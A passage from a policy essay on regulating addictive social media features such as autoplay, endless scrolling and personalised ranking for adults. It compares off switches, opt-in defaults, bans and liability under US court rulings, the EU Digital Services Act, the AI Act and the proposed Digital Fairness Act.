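MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) reports that the Eleventh Circuit approved, for now, a Florida law restricting minors' access to platforms with "addictive features". The judges noted that the law was as likely to affect Truth Social as Instagram, so it didn't seem to favour a political side. The test rule could also be politically neutral, but it would still need a reason that applies to adults, which this ruling doesn't provide.

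SB 976 may affect adults too. From January 2027, platforms must apply its restrictions to everyone they haven't "reasonably determined" to be an adult. A forty-year-old whose age the company can't establish could lose her personalised feed, and the exception for parental consent wouldn't help her. The Ninth Circuit declined to rule on this because California hadn't yet said how companies must check ages. The trial judge had found that software could estimate ages in the background without asking users for anything. That would spare adults from having to prove their age, but the company would have to study them more closely.

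Nelson's opinion is more useful on two other defaults. SB 976 hid like counts from minors unless a parent agreed otherwise. The judges found this probably unconstitutional because a like count is information and the law restricted it based on its content. They noted that California could have encouraged companies to offer voluntary filters instead. But they let California make minors' accounts private by default, because that setting applied regardless of content and plausibly reduced compulsive use.

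Autoplay and endless scrolling are more like the private accounts. They determine whether more material arrives without a tap, and a rule that switches them off by default applies equally to a sermon and a cat video. A state could probably avoid strict scrutiny, but it would still have to prove that these features cause a real problem for adults.

Restricting personalised ranking is a bigger legal risk, because ranking determines which posts people see. The test rule still lets the company remove posts it objects to, or hire editors to choose one front page for everybody. It only stops the company from using a person's behaviour to choose posts for her until she agrees. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Davila, this part of the rule may hardly count as a restriction on the company's speech. If the court decides that personalised ranking is editing and applies strict scrutiny, the state would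 have to explain why it didn't just require an off switch, which would keep the company's feed in place for everyone who didn't turn it off.

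## Choose a remedy that fits what was found

A judge who asks why a state didn't just require an off switch wants to know whether the remedy fits the problem. A shopper who bought a coat because of a false notice needs protection from lies, while a viewer who watched a fourth video because she never decided to stop needs a chance to decide. Neither remedy would help a man who finds an app tedious but stays because his running club is on it.

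Remedies also differ in what they take away from adults who like the product as it is. A legislator who respects those adults will pick the rule that takes away the least and still addresses the problem she has found.

### From honest notices to closed apps

Rules against deceit take nothing of value from those adults, since hardly anyone wants a false notice or a time limit that doesn't work. To justify them, a legislator only has to find that companies tell users untrue things. The rules fail when enforcement is slow, because a company barred from using one misleading phrase can try another while the regulator prepares the next case.

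Disclosure burdens users just as little. It makes sense if people would use a feed differently once they knew how the company ranked it. But few people read disclosures, and those who do can misread them, as many did when X published its ranking weights. Knowing how a feature works also doesn't always help someone resist it.

An off switch suits users who already know they don't want a feature but can't get rid of it. People who like the feature lose nothing. The switch is nearly useless if the company hides it in a menu, resets it after an update or makes the app unpleasant without the feature.

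The law could instead require the company to ask each user, once, whether she wants autoplay. That would suit people who keep watching without deciding to, though everyone would have to tap once to answer. This remedy fails if the company words the question to get a yes, or keeps asking until it gets one.

The test rule goes a little further, because it also switches the features off for people who never express a view. A legislator therefore needs evidence that most of those people would decline the features if asked. People who like the features have to turn them on in the settings, and the company has a strong incentive to help them do so.

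Liability is meant for serious injuries that a court can trace to the company's conduct. How much it harms other users depends on what the company removes to avoid lawsuits.

Banning a feature outright requires a finding that almost nobody would choose it in advance, or that it endangers other people. A ban also affects people who want the feature, such as someone who uses autoplay because their hands are wet from cooking. Companies can also design around a ban. If a law forbids endless scrolling, an app could offer pages of 500 posts each.

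A legislator who wants to ban a whole service has to either show grave harm to others or defend hard paternalism. The ban would also take the service away from people who use it well, and some of the people it is meant to protect will go elsewhere, as some users in the Indian experiment did when their feeds became random.

This order is approximate. TikTok has little to show without recommendations, so turning them off by default might bother its users more than a complete ban on streaks, the counters that reward people for opening an app every day.

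### Why so much depends on the default

In 2003, the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because it steers people towards choices that would leave them better off by their own judgement, and libertarian because people can easily refuse. They argued that a cafeteria has to put some dish first, so it may as well put the healthy one first and still sell cake.

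The best-known evidence that defaults matter comes from pensions. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its savings plan automatically, though anyone could opt out. Participation rose from 49% to 86%. Many of the new members also kept the low contribution rate and cautious fund that the employer had picked for them, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Inertia therefore led more people to save, but it also left some of them with a plan that suited them badly.

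Thaler and Sunstein suggest several ways to pick a default. One is to pick what most people would choose if they had to decide. Another is to pick the option that the fewest people would opt out of. A third is to set no default and make everyone choose.

These methods can give different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app has 1,000 adult users. Of these, 300 want autoplay enough to switch it on, and 200 dislike it enough to switch it off. The other 500 never touch the setting, but if asked, 150 would say they want autoplay and 350 would say they don't.

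| Rule | People who have to act | People left with a setting they would reject if asked |
|---|---|---|
| On, with an off switch | 200 | 350 |
| Off, with an on switch (the test rule) | 300 | 150 |
| The company must ask everyone | 1,000 | 0 |

A majority of 550 would say no to autoplay if asked, which favours the test rule, but fewer people opt out when autoplay starts on, and that favours the company's present default. Asking gives everyone the right setting if they read the question before tapping.

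The result depends on the 500 who never touch the setting. If 350 of them would want autoplay and 150 wouldn't, the test rule would leave 350 people with the wrong setting, while the present default would leave only 150. A company could find out which case is closer to true by asking a random sample of its users, and a legislator could require it to publish the answer before she picks a default for everybody.

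Counting how many people each mistake affects isn't quite enough, because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm. Someone who wrongly gets autoplay may lose twelve minutes every evening, while someone who wrongly doesn't get it has to tap after each video until she finds the setting.

Defaults also work less well when a company wants people to leave them. The employer in the pension study had no reason to talk new staff out of saving. But in 2010, a federal rule stopped American banks charging overdraft fees on cash machine withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer had opted in. The law professor Lauren Willis described in 2013 how banks campaigned hard for consent, and how many of the customers who overdrew most often gave it. A platform could campaign against the test rule's default in the same way, and it can reach its users every time they open the app.

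A libertarian can fairly object to calling the test rule "libertarian paternalism." The rule leaves users free but compels the company, whereas an employer who picks a default for her own pension plan compels nobody.

### What European law already covers

The European Union has tried or considered most of these remedies, so its law is a good place to compare them. Two of its statutes deal with manipulation directly.

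The first is the Digital Services Act. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It targets dark patterns, interface designs that trick or pressure users into choices they would not otherwise make. It does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

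Article 38 applies to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. This lets users turn off personalised ranking, one of the three features in the test rule. Platforms may still make the personalised feed the default.

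The second statute, the AI Act, goes further but applies to far fewer cases. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
2. the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. they therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
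4. the decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The articles of the Act don't define "manipulative", but an introductory recital describes techniques that persuade people into unwanted behaviour, or that nudge them in ways that subvert and impair their autonomy and free choice. This resembles the accounts on which manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. Because the second condition covers effects as well as aims, a company can't escape just by showing that it didn't mean to distort anyone's choices, though it could still argue that the technique itself wasn't "purposefully" manipulative.

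The fourth condition, significant harm, rules out most ordinary complaints about feeds. The notification that an app holds back until half past eleven might meet the first three conditions, but a late night hardly qualifies as significant harm unless it happens very often. The ban would fit a system that pushed a gambler towards losing his house.

### A wider ban on manipulative interfaces

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, which each member state had to write into national law, with a regulation that applies directly across the EU. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the old framework predates the attention economy, influencer marketing and in-app purchases. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still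 have to agree to it.

Article 10 would forbid interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new article would bind every trader with an online interface and cover the practices under consumer law that Article 25 leaves out. In the most serious cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

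An annex lists ten dark patterns that would be unlawful in all circumstances. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), mentions three of them: fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing.

A list like this suits the clearest findings about manipulation. Regulators can apply it without settling what manipulation is, and a libertarian who accepts a rule against fraud can accept most of it. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok argued in their submissions that existing EU law already addresses the harms. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often forbids deceptive design, but she says regulators have had to prove unfairness case by case, and the practices spread anyway.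 If she is right, the list mainly saves time in enforcement, a modest but real benefit.

The general ban is harder to judge because "manipulate" has many meanings. A regulator who agreed with Klenk could treat any feed that ranks by predicted viewing time as manipulative, while one who wanted proof of trickery would find very little to forbid. The Act would be more predictable if it said, as Pepp and colleagues do, that a manipulative feature must bypass people's decisions and exist partly because it does so.

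The proposal also counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the sort of choice that consumer law protects. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see this as confirming an interpretation of the old directive that had emerged over the years (*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). This matters a great deal for platforms because someone can watch free videos all evening without buying anything. A strict libertarian will reply that the user has handed nothing over, so there is no transaction to protect.

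The proposal is less clear about people who are only temporarily vulnerable. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances and not only from age or disability, but the proposal requires the circumstance to be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that exhaustion and loneliness also change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect them. The woman who gives in to the app when she is tired may not be vulnerable enough for the law, although the software picked that moment because she was vulnerable. The message the app held back was true, so it isn't a fake notification either, and her case would probably depend on the general ban.

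### An off switch for autoplay

Article 17 deals with addictive design, the proposal's term for features said to encourage compulsive or excessive use. Fernandes and Palumbo write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and a recent one about children are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI among the features covered. For adults, companies would mostly have to provide a way to turn these features off.

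Together with Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, this would let adults on very large platforms turn off all three features in the test rule, but it would not change the default settings.

Commission officials discussed turning such features off by default as early as 2025, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in an account of lobbying republished by the human rights organisation BHRRC. The impact assessment, the study that accompanies a proposal, examined a rule that would have disabled attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected this rule partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

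The two reasons deserve different weight. Disruption to consumers falls on the adults whose choices the libertarian wants to protect. Lost revenue is a weaker reason if it comes from minutes that people would have declined, though it still matters to users if it pays for a free service they value. As the invented example of 1,000 users shows, the Commission would need to know what people who never touch the setting would say if asked before it could weigh the two.

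In its public consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to stay off until the consumer opts in. But people choose whether to answer a consultation, and this figure leaves out those who opposed action, so a legislator can't infer from it what the typical user would want.

EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) called for fairness "by design and by default", not just an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that Article 17 leaves people to protect themselves against features that companies deliberately design and test. She compares it to cookie banners, which companies made so hard to navigate that people blamed the privacy law for the nuisance.

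The evidence on self-control supports part of this objection. In the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, nearly everyone set limits once the researchers offered them the tool. Many people might therefore use an off switch on the first screen, though very few would use one four menus down. The comparison with cookies is weaker, because a person visits hundreds of websites but uses only a few video apps. Answering one question per app would be a small nuisance if the company had to remember the answer.

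Article 29 may help here because it would forbid any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. If regulators enforce it, a company that hid the switch or pestered people to turn autoplay back on would break the law. The American banks faced no similar obstacle strong enough to keep their default in place.

Domínguez de Olazábal also raises a legal question that Parliament should settle. A company that offers the switch might claim that the feature can no longer be unlawful under Article 10. That defence is reasonable for people who saw the switch and left autoplay on, but weak for people who never saw it, because their not using the switch doesn't show that they chose autoplay.

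Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, make a broader case for strict rules. They say manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If so, a company that loses autoplay will look for another way to keep people on its platform for as long, and a list of features will always be a little out of date. The proposal addresses this by letting the Commission add dark patterns to the list without a new law.

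### What is an hour worth?

Domínguez de Olazábal reports that, according to the impact assessment, the measures would prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 a year for each of roughly 450 million people, or 8 cents a day.

This total covers the whole proposal, from subscription traps to hidden fees, so it can't justify Article 17 on its own. Lost time seems to make up a good part of it. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* that problematic digital practices cost individuals €10.3 billion a year, according to official data. A law can't prevent more harm than exists, so if that figure counts only money and covers the same practices, at least €3.4 billion of the €13.7 billion must be time or something else that isn't money.

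The estimated loss therefore depends on how one prices the time. Suppose a woman watches videos for an hour longer than she planned. The hour is worth €7 to her, and the best other use of it would have been worth €10, so she has lost €3. An economist who counted the full €10 as a loss would be treating the videos as worthless, and would also count Ruth, who loves her evenings of gardening and comedy, as losing €10 for every hour she enjoys. To estimate the loss correctly, the economist has to count only the hours people would decline, and subtract what those hours were worth to them from what the best other use would have been worth.

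People may also spend the saved time on something similar. In the deactivation experiment, people who quit Facebook spent about three quarters of the saved time on other apps. An off switch that applied to every app would lose less of the saved time this way than one person leaving one platform. Still, counting each minute off one app as a minute regained would greatly overestimate the time people get back.

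### The libertarian objection to Article 17

A libertarian can object even to a rule that requires an off switch for autoplay. The company built the app and users install it voluntarily, yet Article 17 forbids them to agree on an app that always plays the next video. A follower of Nozick will consider that reason enough to reject the rule. A follower of Mill will find the objection weak, because an adult who wants autoplay loses nothing.

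Other objections are better. As ITIF pointed out, "excessive" could describe the use of any engaging medium, so a regulator has to decide how much is too much. The Commission's power to extend the blacklist also supports Glaeser's worry that mild paternalism grows. A later Commission could move autoplay from the list of features with a switch to the list of forbidden ones, if Parliament lets it treat autoplay as a dark pattern.

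Small firms would also face costs, because Article 10 applies to a shop with one web page as much as to TikTok. Companies would have only twelve months after the law enters into force to redesign their interfaces. Retailers' associations asked lawmakers to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps and to spare businesses that already comply, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Consumer groups disagree, and Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation told AFP that the proposal would give people back control over how much time and money they spend online.

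On balance, the off switch imposes very little on anyone who likes the product, and the evidence that many adults use apps more than they planned is enough to justify it. The same evidence doesn't justify open-ended powers to forbid features, because nobody has yet shown how much of the extra use each feature causes.

### Letting users sue

Regulators write rules in advance, while courts can act after someone is hurt. Joel Wertheimer, a plaintiff's lawyer, wants American law to rely more on courts. In an exchange with Nat Purser, published before any jury had ruled against the platforms, he proposes narrowing Section 230 so that users can sue over harmful recommendations. He compares Section 230 to the law that shields gun makers when a murderer uses their product, and says most courts have given platforms more protection than the First Amendment requires. Under his proposal, Netflix could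 still suggest films and even try to maximise viewing. It would be liable only if it recommended things without due care and caused harm.

Purser replies that the real obstacle is the lack of a clear injury. Smokers got lung cancer, and cigarette companies had lied about it, so the tobacco suits could rely on fraud and failure to warn rather than on addictiveness. The harms of scrolling are "psychological, variable, and diffuse", and the causation may be reversed, since loneliness may lead a person to use an app more. Purser would rather leave adults alone and rely on changing social norms.

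Wertheimer answers that the tobacco cases also looked hopeless for years. Tobacco companies, too, argued that nobody could trace a particular cancer to a particular brand, and overcoming that argument took long litigation. He disputes Purser's claim that nobody reduced smoking by redesigning cigarettes. He says nicotine gum and pouches deliver the drug with much less damage, and he thinks liability could push platforms towards similar redesigns.

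In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury moved the law toward Wertheimer's position when it found against Meta and Google in a case brought by a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. Section 230 didn't end the case because her lawyers challenged the apps' design rather than any particular post. The verdict counts against Purser's prediction that courts were unlikely to treat "making content too engaging" as a defect. But it doesn't bind other courts or settle what a company owes someone who started using the app as an adult, knowing what it was for.

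Liability also has a flaw specific to free services. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature brings in €1 a year from each of 10 million users, who would each have paid €3 for it. It also seriously harms 100 people, who each win €200,000 in damages.

- The company gains €10 million and pays €20 million, so it drops the feature.
- Users lose €30 million worth of enjoyment.
- Counting everyone, the feature was worth €40 million and did €20 million of harm.

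Whether the company keeps the feature depends heavily on how many victims sue and win. If all 100 do, the company pays for all of the harm but collects only a quarter of the benefit, so it removes a feature that a careful legislator might have kept. If only 10 do, it pays €2 million and keeps the feature, and would keep it even if users got no benefit from it.

Lawsuits hardly work at all for small losses, because nobody sues over twelve minutes. Wertheimer points out that lawyers like him, who earn nothing if they lose, don't take cases with little chance of winning. Even a successful case over a few lost evenings would hardly repay the work, so liability will reach the few people with severe injuries but not the millions who stay up slightly too late.

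A reader of the exchange pointed out that a company liable only for harms it knows about has a reason not to look for them. Legislators could avoid this by requiring companies to test features on adults and report the results, or by holding them liable for harms a reasonable test would have found.

### What libertarians can support

Some remedies add to people's options without removing any. Glaeser favours making more self-control tools available. Courts can enforce the limits users set for themselves, so a company that promises to close the app at ten has to do it. Someone like Owen, who regrets his viewing most mornings, could then set a limit in the morning that he can't undo at midnight.

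Letting users choose their own ranking software goes further. On Bluesky, people can already pick an outside service to filter or order the posts they see. If every large platform allowed this, a user could choose a feed that stops after twenty minutes, and firms could compete to rank posts without selling anybody's attention. The law could help simply by not backing platforms that try to block such tools. In 2021 Facebook closed the account of Louis Barclay, a British developer, and threatened legal action over his browser extension, which let people empty their feeds by unfollowing everyone at once. Some libertarians will say he had broken the terms he agreed to, while others will ask why the state should help a company stop users from changing what their own feeds show.

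Outside software that ranks your feed creates a privacy problem because it also reads what your friends wrote for you. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, got data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app that only a small fraction of them had installed. Users would also have to look for the software, and people who never change a setting are the least likely to do so.

Data portability, the right to take one's data to another service, makes leaving easier, and EU data protection law already gives people a version of it. A user can take her photographs and posts to a new service, but she can't use it to message friends who stay on the old one. To help the man with the running club, services would have to exchange messages with one another, as telephone networks do. He could then leave the app and still hear about Sunday's run. A strict libertarian will resist a law that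 forces companies to connect, but a less strict one may accept it because the freedom to leave is worth little without it.

### Matching remedies to findings

Several findings may be true of the same app, so a legislator may need more than one remedy. She should justify each remedy with evidence for the finding it depends on.

| What the evidence shows | Remedy that fits | What it doesn't justify |
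|---|---|---|
| Adults know how the feed works and enjoy it | None | A limit for their own good, unless one accepts hard paternalism |
| The company lies, or ignores a setting the user chose | A ban on the practice, with fines and repayment | Limits on honest features |
| People would use the feed differently if they knew how it worked | Disclosure, in words they will read at the moment it matters | A new default |
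| Some users want a feature gone and can't remove it | An off switch that is easy to find and stays off | Turning the feature off for everyone |
| Many people keep watching without deciding to | A question to each user, asked once | A ban on the feature |
| Most people who never touch the setting would also turn it off if asked | Off by default, with a ban on pestering | A ban on the feature |
| People decide to continue and later regret it | Limits they set in advance and the company must honour | Limits they can't refuse |
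| The app times messages for moments when users are weakest | A ban on that kind of timing | Restrictions on the messages themselves |
| People stay only because others do | Portability, connected services, help with leaving together | A finding that the company manipulated them |
| A design seriously injures identifiable people | Liability, with a duty to test | Damages for every wasted evening |
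| A kind of ranking endangers people who don't use the app | A rule aimed at that ranking, under the harm principle | Rules on autoplay for cooking videos |
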